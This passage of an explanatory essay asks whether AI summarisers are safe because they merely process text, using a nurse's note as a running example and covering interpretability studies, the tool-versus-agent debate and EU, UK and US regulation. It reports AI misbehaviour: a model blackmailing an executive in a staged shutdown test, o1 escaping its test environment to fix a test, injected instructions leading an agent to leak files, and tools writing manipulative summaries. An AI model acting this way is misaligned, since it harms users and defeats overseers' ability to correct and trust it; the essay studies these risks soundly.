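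So in this model, summarising depends on processing that copying out an answer hardly needs. This is strong evidence against the idea that a request for a summary uses only the simple parts of a model. It is weaker evidence that summarising requires chains of reasoning, because translation and sonnet writing also got worse. On ordinary text, the researchers found that the model still wrote fluent continuations without its workspace but lost track of details such as the topic of a clinical paper. A summariser that can't keep track of the topic would do badly even if it never needed to reason.

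The surviving tasks also appear to involve inference. In another test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. It was using the passage's language, which the text never names, without relying on the workspace. This looks like automatic inference rather than deliberate reasoning.

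*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method detects something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations fitted after the results are in. The evidence about summarising doesn't depend on the comparison with brains, because suppressing the patterns made the summaries worse, whatever the patterns are called.

### Guesses about people

A model can also infer things about the people in a text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for details such as each person's location, income and sex. The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, matched the human labellers' answer about 85% of the time. Some clues were slight, such as one person's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a way of turning at junctions best known from Melbourne.

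Those models were told to guess. It is harder to show that a model makes such guesses when nobody asks. In an example from an appendix to the workspace study, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied entirely in Russian. A tool that translates a model's activity into sentences indicated that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The word-listing method found nothing specifically Russian that early. The results differ on when the model made the guess, but the reply is hard to explain unless the model guessed at some point that the user was Russian.

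A summariser could similarly guess from the name Okafor where the patient's family comes from. The guess might not appear in the summary but could still affect which of her needs the summariser mentions, much as changing "Mr" to "Mrs" affected Gemma's summaries of care records.

### Summaries from memory

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text adds to a summary when the model already knows the book. They chose 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of every book from its title and author, and five from the full text. For the full-text summaries, the researchers told the models not to use anything they already knew.

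The two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. With five summaries of each kind there were 25 pairs per book, so the scores ran from −25 (the summary written from the full text always won) to 25 (the summary written from memory always won). The average was negative for every combination of writer and judge, so having the book usually helped.

Four books were notable exceptions. Memory won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses*, and some combinations of writer and judge gave it more than 20 points for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. When Gemini wrote the summaries, memory scored between 19 and 25 for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. The researchers read a sample of the summaries for these books and generally agreed with the scores.

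Some of these wins reflect failures of reading. Gemini tended to go through books chapter by chapter, and some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has many chapters, were incomplete. *The Count of Monte Cristo* has nearly half a million words, and models often neglect the middle of very long inputs. The judges also looked for completeness rather than accuracy, so an invented event, such as a duel, could have helped a summary win.

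A model that can summarise *Hamlet* from its title still has that knowledge when it is given the play. Telling the model to ignore what it knows may not work, and checking the summary against the play wouldn't show whether it had, because a true statement about the plot could come from the text or from memory. Researchers could test this by changing the text, for example so that Ophelia lives, and seeing which version the summary follows.

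Although the model hasn't memorised Mrs Okafor's case, it has learned from many other medical texts what usually follows a missed dose, so the word "non-compliant" in its summary may come more from those texts than from anything the nurse said. A summary is based on its source alone only if the model uses its other knowledge just to understand the source's words, and asking for a summary doesn't guarantee that.

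### A narrow task and a narrow system

A model that writes a line for a patient's record may be able to do much more than that narrow task. Sonnet 4.5, the model in the summarising experiment, also appears in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) as an email assistant in a staged test. It discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes responded to this situation with blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did too, but only after the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test.

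The model needed only different text and, in real use, a connection to a mailbox to go from summariser to email assistant. A request for a summary limits what the model should produce but does not remove its other abilities. Someone who looks only at the model's written reasoning may also miss some of what it does. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that if models can reason extensively without writing anything, developers will find it harder to understand the models' motives or catch dangerous planning.

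Some systems compute less. Fu and colleagues recount that the earliest summarisers scored each sentence by the frequency of certain words, its position and whether it contained a cue phrase, then copied the best ones. A program like this can run on the nurse's note without representing a patient, a daughter or a flight of stairs, and it can't be prompted to book a visit. But it also can't work out who "she" is, merge two sentences, or write different versions for the pharmacist and the physiotherapist.

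Small models trained only to summarise, using pairs of documents and summaries, fall somewhere in between. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared a model before and after such training. In 62% of its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on, attention became concentrated on fewer words. That fits with a specialised summariser learning to select, but it doesn't show how much the model infers from what it selects.

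Small models are probably much worse at chains of steps they don't write out. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on a question that asks for a birth year but doesn't name the person, whom the model must identify first. Without background text, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, got about half of these questions right, and most of the others scored close to chance. Even the largest lost most of their advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. When the question took only one step and had no background text, every model scored at least 99%.

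A small model can still make single-step inferences, including bad ones. For example, the small Gemma model described women's needs more vaguely than men's. Size also seems to have little effect on which information a model keeps, since *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that large and small models prioritise broadly similar information.

A narrow system would have other drawbacks for the clinic. A model trained on news stories and their summaries would need new training for nurses' notes, and probably again for hospital letters, whereas a general model can attempt either from a one-line request. Older summarisers also accepted much shorter inputs, so engineers had to split a book into parts, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries. If the clinic did the same with a long patient file, the summary could lose the link between a condition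 in one part and the advice in another, as happened with the vegetables.

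## The argument that tools are safe because they do not reason

People who hope that a text-processing system is harmless because it only handles text rely on three premises:

1. Transcribing, condensing and formatting text takes no reasoning.
2. A system that does not reason cannot plan or deceive.
3. A system that cannot plan or deceive is safe.

If all three hold, a system that only transcribes, condenses and formats is safe. The third premise usually goes unstated.

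Published versions of the argument tend to lack one of its parts. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, comes close to the second premise. She calls AI a tool because an agent acts with forethought and intention, which machines currently can't do. But her subject is how people should talk about AI, and she warns against depending on it too much. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the view that agents are the danger and that language models used as tools are "largely harmless". It reaches the safe conclusion without the first premise, because it treats those same models as planners. The EU AI Act has a related idea in its exemption for certain narrow procedural tasks.

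### Karnofsky's tool reasons but does not act

Holden Karnofsky's defence of tools is much better known, and it doesn't depend on the claim that tools do not reason. He made it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for a driver to follow or ignore.

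Karnofsky's tool follows two instructions. The first is to calculate which action would most increase some quantity the user cares about, given a fixed set of data. The second is to summarise the calculation, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action instead of summarising it. Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's instructions tells it to cause any outcome, so there is no reason to expect a deceptive summary. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person.

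A tool of this kind might read the nurse's note, compare a phone call, a home visit and a change of prescription, and explain its ranking to a doctor. That is reasoning in the full sense. Karnofsky allowed for tools that do all this, so evidence that summarising takes inference doesn't refute him. But his tool's second instruction is to write a summary, and a doctor who relies on that summary could be misled by a phrase like "visit arranged" as easily as the colleague who reads Mrs Okafor's record.

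### Testing the premises

The first premise fares differently depending on what "reasoning" means.

| Task | Does it take inference? | Does it take a chain of reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sound into words | Yes, because the sound leaves several possibilities open | No |
| Punctuating and filling in fields | Often, because speakers leave out commas and reasons | Seldom |
| Working out who "she" is | Yes | Seldom |
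| Choosing what to keep | Not while a fixed rule runs, though somebody had to choose the rule | No |
| Rewording | Yes, even to tell which changes are safe | Sometimes |

The premise that summarizing requires no reasoning is false if reasoning includes every inference, and roughly true if it means only chains of steps. The narrower meaning suits the argument better, because planning takes such chains. But this premise is about what a task requires, and the next one is about what a system does. Unlike a program that chooses which sentences to copy by counting words, a general language model may reason even on a task that doesn't require it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used for two-step questions, its summaries also got much worse.

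The second premise is plausible for planning, which involves comparing actions by their outcomes. It is weaker for deception, because a system can systematically mislead people without reasoning about them. Suppose a clinic tries two versions of a simple program. Whenever a note contains the word "visit", one version writes "visit requested" and the other writes "visit arranged". Staff query the first wording in 10% of cases and the second in 1%, so the clinic keeps the second to save time. The program doesn't predict how anyone will react, and the clinic only wanted fewer queries, but it has still selected a program whose wording stops staff from asking, even when no visit has been arranged.

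On the third premise, a system can hurt people without planning or deceiving. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

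These failures don't show that a tool which infers is dangerous in the way people fear agents are. The second premise, if true, rules out planning in systems that don't reason, but it implies nothing about systems that do. A program that works out who "she" refers to has made an inference without comparing any courses of action. Even *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a critique of tool AI by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, defines tools as systems confined to "informational or inferential tasks".

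### What danger takes besides inference

To work against people, a system would also need a goal, something that makes it favour some outcomes in the world over others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had argued in an earlier essay that an AI needs goals even to distil information, because it has to pick a few good answers from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky quoted this and found it vague. A sentence-copier also picks a few summaries out of many, but its scoring rule does not depend on what happens after somebody reads them. Such a limited goal is much less worrying than a goal about the world, the kind Bengio and colleagues want to leave out of their predictor.

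The harm a system can do also depends on what it can affect. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives the example of hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions make an agent send out confidential information. If somebody hid such an instruction in a patient's letter, a summariser with no access to other systems could write a bad summary, but the same model with access to the clinic's email could send the patient's file to the outsider.

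A system with memory can pursue a goal over many occasions. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) recommends using fresh copies of a system that keep no memory of earlier questions, partly because this makes it harder for several systems to cooperate in deceiving people. In a clinic, though, the patient's record can act as a memory. If next month's summariser repeats "non-compliant" from Mrs Okafor's file, the error persists even though the model has no memory of her.

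Training can supply a goal that nobody intended, especially when it rewards results. Narayanan and Kapoor point to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, when the system is trained to pursue a single score over a long period. One program in a boat-racing game learned to keep circling part of the course, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Influencing readers would bring a summariser little reward if it were trained to resemble a human editor's work, but a great deal if it were rewarded whenever a reader accepted its summary without a query, as the clinic's choice of "visit arranged" shows.

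### Armstrong on who judges the summary

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questioned Karnofsky's summarising step in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined asking a superintelligent tool, with no objectives except those people give it, to prevent human suffering. It might list two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but people using a tool could choose the second.

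Armstrong thought the real list would be much harder to use. Thousands of ways to kill or lobotomise people might come before the first acceptable plan. Users could refine the request, but only if they understood the plans. An efficient plan would be a long series of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, with no "kill all humans" label. Nobody could tell from the steps what the plan would do, so people would have to judge it by the tool's summary.

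The tool therefore needs criteria for a good summary. Suppose its designers decide that a summary is good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on what counts as agreeing, the tool could then put any of these plans first:

- Kill everyone, summarised as "cure all humans".
- Lobotomise everyone, with the same summary.
- Turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree, with a summary that also promises them each a pony.

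Criteria that ignore people's reactions have a different weakness. If the designers forget to include something that matters, such as people's freedom to run their own lives, the tool can sacrifice it without the summary scoring any worse. Armstrong concludes that the criteria for a good summary play the same role as an agent's goal and are just as hard to get right.

This is the same problem as with the distortion measure, but much more is at stake. If the measure gives a plan's side effects no weight, a summary that omits them gets a perfect score.

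People can't easily use the tool to choose the criteria either. They could ask it for several summaries and pick the best, but they would need to know what plan each one described. Practising on small problems might not prepare the system for plans that change the whole world. Armstrong concedes that people could check some summaries at random, which he considers better than releasing an agent but not much protection.

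Armstrong also sees an advantage in tools, but one that carries a risk. An agent could carry out a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People following a tool's advice would stop after the first deaths, so a tool looking for plans that succeed would reject this one. For the same reason, it would favour plans that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he adds that the tool itself may be its owners' most effective resource, so the best plan may be one that gives it more to do.

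Several readers replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque superintelligence, while Karnofsky was imagining something weaker whose workings people could inspect. One accused Armstrong of reading intentions into software and offered the spam filter as a counterexample, because engineers know how it works and what to adjust. Another answered that most methods were already harder to understand than a simple spam filter. Armstrong's assumption of opacity has held up well, since the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace a model's steps still fails on most prompts. His assumption of superintelligence matters more for the clinic, where someone can discover that "visit arranged" is wrong by making a phone call, without understanding the model.

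### Yudkowsky on explaining a plan

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) also focuses on the step that explains the result. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program whose last line reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that this line assumes a solution to an unsolved problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence because it predicts the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

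The obvious remedy, rewarding the tool for giving people accurate beliefs about its plans, could fail. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the tool may tell people something false because believing it leads to an outcome the tool scores as good.

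Yudkowsky argued that an instruction such as "just make suggestions" has to be translated from English into mathematics, and that the danger may lie in the mathematics. He thought Karnofsky's design needed the same specialists as a safe agent would, but he didn't claim that the design was wrong or that any particular failure was certain.

Both objections are about systems that choose what to tell people by predicting what people will do, which a word-counting summariser doesn't do. A language model falls in between if its training used people's ratings of its answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models broaden scientific conclusions partly because raters like confident answers. If so, this is a small, everyday case of Armstrong's problem, in which a summary does well because people agree that it is good.

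### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a partial answer by distinguishing advice that aims at a result from advice that aims at a result *if the client accepts the advice*. Suppose a tool advises a manager to send Mrs Okafor a carer every day, and can either mention the cost or leave it out. Suppose also that the plan is worth 10 if the manager accepts it and nothing otherwise.

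| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cost | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Leaves out the cost | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

A tool that maximises the expected result will leave out the cost, because doing so raises the expected result from 5 to 9. A tool that maximises the value if accepted scores both versions at 10, so it gains nothing by hiding the cost. This removes the incentive to manipulate, which is the main cause of Armstrong's seductive plans.

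But the second tool gains nothing by mentioning the cost either. Something else has to make its description accurate and complete, so we still need to say what counts as a good summary. Drexler concedes part of this when he writes that avoiding plans that satisfy a request in perverse ways depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over systems that give good advice.

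Drexler's case for bounded services is more directly relevant to summarising. Translation software ideally contains knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and people's motives, because it has to translate texts about all of them. Google's system already represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever their language, which suggests it worked with meanings as well as words. Yet its task is still to take in one string of text and put out another, and nobody had to define translation formally to keep it to that task. Drexler concludes that a system can contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any aims in it, and that training a system for a single task usually keeps it to that task.

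A summariser fits the same description, which is a better argument for its safety than the claim that it doesn't reason. However, Drexler was describing systems that engineers had trained to translate, whereas the model that summarises the nurse's note may also write code and answer email. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler held that his general picture still fitted, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. The limits on such models come mostly from what people connect them to. A string of text is harmless in a record that a colleague checks, but it may cause harm if the booking system treats it as a command.

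### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues that tools won't stay tools even if they are safe, for reasons of cost and ability.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an instant program can at most double its speed. Suppose the clinic's program takes 2 seconds to summarise a note and a colleague takes 58 seconds to check it. Making the program instant would save about 3% of the total time, while dropping the check would make the process 30 times as fast. Gwern expects people to check less anyway as they come to trust a tool, and says they also lose the skill to check.

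Gwern argues that a system which can act will make better inferences, because it can choose what to look at and how long to spend on a problem, and it can gather more data. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when not to act. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of the input to focus on. These choices may improve a summary without giving the system any new way to affect the world.

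The wish to avoid guessing can lead people to give a summariser more access and more ability to act. A summariser that can only read the note has to write "visit requested". One that can also read the booking system can check whether anyone has confirmed the visit. The clinic might then let it message the nurse about the stairs, and later let it book the visit. Each step makes the record more accurate or saves time, but also makes the program more like an agent.

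*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about extinction risk from AI, goes further, saying that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also points out that companies build agents because customers want them.

### Two recent defences of tools

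In *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, looks at a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence together and doesn't define a tool by whether it reasons. Systems with only one of these three properties cause the least trouble. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small general language model, and AlphaGo, which plays Go extremely well. Systems with two need serious management, and he wants nobody to build systems that have all three to a high degree.

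By this test, a capable general model that summarises notes already has two of the three properties, and connecting it to the booking system with permission to act would move it towards the third. Aguirre adds that tools are not inherently unsafe, as a pet tiger is, but can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw can. He is unsure whether people can manage powerful ones. For systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee that limits what they can do, with an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. Engineers can currently prove such guarantees only for fairly short programs.

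Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident. They separate capability, what a system is able to do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability may keep growing and propose to limit power instead. Their methods mostly come from existing engineering:

- **Least privilege:** a system gets access only to what its task requires.
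- **Fail-safes and circuit breakers:** a system falls back to a safe state when something goes wrong, or stops when it crosses a set limit.
- **Reversible actions:** people can undo what the system has done.
- **Auditing and monitoring:** people test the system at intervals and watch it for unusual behaviour, instead of approving every decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that requiring a person to approve everything tends to fail, because either the person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins. Unlike Gwern, they expect poorly controlled systems to make too many errors to be worth using. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never get a more important job. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system works against its users' intentions on a huge scale, a speculative risk.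 By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, including the idea that control is enough without alignment (making a system's aims match what people want). The disagreement depends largely on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a person who reviews a system's work may be unable to tell when it is misleading them, and safety will have to depend more on limiting what the system can access.

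### Safety from limited reach and checkable output

A narrower argument for tools survives these objections, and it doesn't mention reasoning:

1. The system can only give text to a person, and has no other way to affect anything.
2. That person can check the text against its source, and does so before acting on anything serious.
3. So errors, and any attempt to mislead, will probably come to light before they do much harm.

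This fits the nurse's note well. The clinic can display the note beside the summary, and a colleague who sees "I've asked for a visit" next to "visit arranged" will quickly spot the problem, whether the model guessed the phrase, reasoned its way to it or copied it from another record.

Both premises can fail in practice. Checking a summary of a 300-page file may take a colleague as long as reading the file. Some faults also don't show up in any single summary, such as Gemma's vaguer descriptions of women's needs.

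Random checks can take a long time to catch a rare fault. If a clinic checks one note in 20 and a fault occurs in 1% of notes, a check will find it about once in every 2,000 notes. By then the program will have produced around 20 faulty notes. That may be tolerable if each one leads to a late phone call, but not if the program can change a prescription by itself, because the patient may take the wrong dose before anyone looks.

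The argument also gives the least assurance where Karnofsky hoped for the greatest benefits. Nobody can yet check a superintelligent tool's plan for curing cancer as easily as a pharmacist can check a line of summary against a 24-word note. If the tool also summarizes the plan, reading the summary more carefully won't help.

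## How regulators separate processing text from interpreting it

To decide which text-processing programs need official scrutiny, several regulators have tried to separate handling text from interpreting it. The European Union, Britain and the United States draw the line in different places, and Britain changed where it draws the line in July 2026.

### The EU's definition of AI

The EU's AI Act applies only to software that counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition, under which an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce results such as text, forecasts, advice or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a program that deletes every sentence of fewer than five words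 would not count. A language model that summarises the nurse's note does count, and so does one that only transcribes her recording.

The Act uses "infers" in roughly the engineer's sense, so even a language model that only copied the note would qualify.

Most of the Act's heavier duties, such as assessing risks and providing for human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Software can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside body's approval, or because its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including employment, policing, border control, the courts and essential public services. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products.

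Keeping an ordinary patient record isn't one of the listed uses. But suppose Mrs Okafor lives in Dublin, and a public body uses the nurse's note to decide whether she qualifies for home care. Evaluating people's eligibility for essential public services is on the list, so software intended for that purpose is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

### The exemption for procedural tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

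- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

Recital 53, part of the preamble, gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates.

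The Act covers a tool because it infers, but may still exempt it because its task is clerical. The definition is about how software produces its output, while the exemption is about how much that output affects a decision, so an exemption is not evidence that a tool works without inference.

The recital's first example is turning unstructured data into structured data. The clinic's form did this to the nurse's note, and the word "Refused" came from the form. If the Dublin office's form has a required box for why an applicant misses medication, a program that fills it in could damage Mrs Okafor's application while doing a task the recital treats as low-risk.

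The European Commission's draft would close part of this gap by reading the exemptions narrowly. The Commission says software is unlikely to count as procedural if it makes a value judgement about data that matters to a decision, for example by labelling material "useful" or "less useful", or by scoring or ranking it. A program that handles visa applications may scan the files, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or assess an applicant's credibility.

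By this test, a summary is harder to exempt than a transcript. To cut the nurse's note to two statements, a program has to treat the other two as less useful, even if it never labels them that way. If trouble with stairs would entitle Mrs Okafor to help, leaving it out could decide her case. However, the Commission exempts a case-law database that summarises published judgments for the public and court staff.

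The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting from nurses' notes which applicants will neglect their medicine is, however simple the calculation. Calling Mrs Okafor "non-compliant" is a borderline case. The word may be only a clumsy paraphrase of one event, but if the office uses it to sort applicants, the office is evaluating her behaviour.

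A company can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output, because the Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Nor can it obtain the exemption by splitting the work between several programs, since programs that jointly influence a decision count as one system. The company decides for itself whether it qualifies, but it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the company's decision and impose penalties.

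The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Transcripts and summaries for judges

The European Commission's draft is most explicit about interpretation in the part on judges. Software is on the high-risk list if its maker intends it to help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Finding documents doesn't count as interpreting them, but software that goes on to "assign a meaning, resolve an ambiguity, or draw legal conclusions" is likely to be high-risk. The aim is to protect judicial decisions from bias, error and opacity, and to keep the final decision with a person.

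If Mrs Okafor's care led to a court case, a program that transcribed the hearing would not be high-risk, even if it separated the speakers, added punctuation, and corrected names and legal terms. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights, but it classifies the program by its purpose, which is technical. The Commission says its conclusion could be different for software that then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments for the judge.

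But the transcription program has already resolved ambiguities, such as whether a speaker said "can" or "can't" and where each sentence ends. The Commission also leaves out programs that reconstruct a timeline from the evidence, because it says they organise material without drawing conclusions from it. Yet to put Mrs Okafor's visit on a timeline, a program has to work out which Tuesday the nurse meant.

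In the Commission's other examples, the classification depends more on what the output is for than on how much interpretation the task takes. Turning a judgment into plain language for a press release takes a good deal of interpretation, but software for that is not high-risk because it doesn't affect how the court decides the case. If a lawyer for Mrs Okafor's family used the same program as the judge to summarise the nurse's evidence, that use would fall outside this part of the list because the lawyer doesn't act on the court's behalf.

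### Britain's change of position on medical scribes

British health regulators at first separated transcribing from summarising in their guidance on ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinician's notes, but later dropped the distinction. In April 2025, NHS England advised that products which only transcribe were "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise probably were, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). By June, according to SSLMCS, NHS England was insisting that any scribe that summarises consultations have at least Class 1 device status.

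On 29 July 2026 the medical device regulator, the MHRA, treated summarising the same way as transcribing in its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under the guidance, a scribe is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Software is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation, organises what was said into structured data, suggests clinical codes or drafts letters, with a clinician to review the result. It is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it decides which tests a patient needs and orders them by itself.

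In one example, whether a program is a device does depend on inference. A program that suggests codes is not a device if it matches them to clinical terms somebody said aloud and doesn't deduce them from anything implicit. The nurse never said "non-compliant", so the example would not cover a program designed to suggest that code from "didn't take her tablets again". The limit for summaries is looser. The maker must not intend the product to provide "information beyond what was discussed". Whether "non-compliant" adds such information depends on whether the reader takes it to mean that Mrs Okafor refused her tablets.

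The MHRA expects makers to design their products to limit invented content, but holds that unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe that wrongly writes "visit arranged" therefore remains outside medical device law. Advertising can bring a product under that law, however. One of the nine examples is a scribe that works exactly like the ordinary summariser but counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

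The two bodies explained the change to hospital managers in a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They wanted the rules to be clearer and proportionate to the risk, and they expect scribes to reduce paperwork and free time for appointments. Clinicians must review and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that the NHS's safety requirements apply whether or not a product is a medical device. It warns that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, and suggests that buyers ask whether the summaries are extractive or abstractive, although the answer doesn't determine whether the product is a device.

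Doctors' organisations objected. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians describes scribes as "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to include in a summary. That description is fair, but harmless software can make inferences too, so making inferences isn't enough reason to regulate every scribe as a device. The college's better argument is that similar products may face different rules because their makers market them differently. The college also expects more of the responsibility for a harmful summary to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals.

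BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the same objections. Critics worry that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. They also point out that scribes may discard sound they treat as inessential before transcribing it. A colleague who has only the text can't recover what is missing, though a clinician who was in the room may remember it. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator has opened an inquiry into these tools.

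### The American test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the basis for the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excludes some medical software from device regulation in the United States. Software that stores, converts or displays patient records can be excluded, provided its maker doesn't intend it to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. This is close to a legal version of the distinction between processing text and interpreting it.

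However, a separate exclusion covers some software that does interpret. As outlined in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and by the CITI Program, it has four criteria, which are roughly these:

1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
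4. It allows the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the last criterion is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

A program might read the nurse's note together with last month's record, suggest that Mrs Okafor stopped her tablets because they made her sick, and recommend a different drug. This is reasoning in the full sense. In Britain, a program intended to do this would be a medical device. In the United States, it might not be regulated as a device if the doctor could see the note, the earlier complaint of nausea and the evidence about the drug's side effects. If the program sent the same advice to the daughter, it would probably be a device, because the exclusion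 covers only software that advises professionals.

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. According to Covington, critics thought the earlier version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the head of the FDA as saying that the new guidance should "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They add that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

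### Inference, consequences and checking

No regulator has ruled on the nurse's note, so the entries in this table are only likely readings of the rules. The EU column covers the decision on home care in Dublin. The other two columns apply when a clinician reviews the output.

| What the program does | EU AI Act | MHRA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the recording | Probably not high-risk | Not a device | Probably not a device |
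| Fills in the form | Probably exempt, unless it evaluates her | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Writes "Patient non-compliant; poor mobility; visit arranged" | Uncertain | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests why she missed her tablets and what to do about it | High-risk | Device | Possibly not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |

Regulators don't seem to draw these lines by how much inference a task takes, because they treat the form leniently even though filling it in from the nurse's note took more guesses than producing the transcript did. They have a practical reason not to rely on inference alone, since transcription also takes inference, and a law that regulated every program that infers would treat dictation software like software that recommends a drug. Inference does count in some places, such as the MHRA's example about codes and the Commission's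 remark about resolving ambiguities, but mostly as a sign that software is getting close to a decision.

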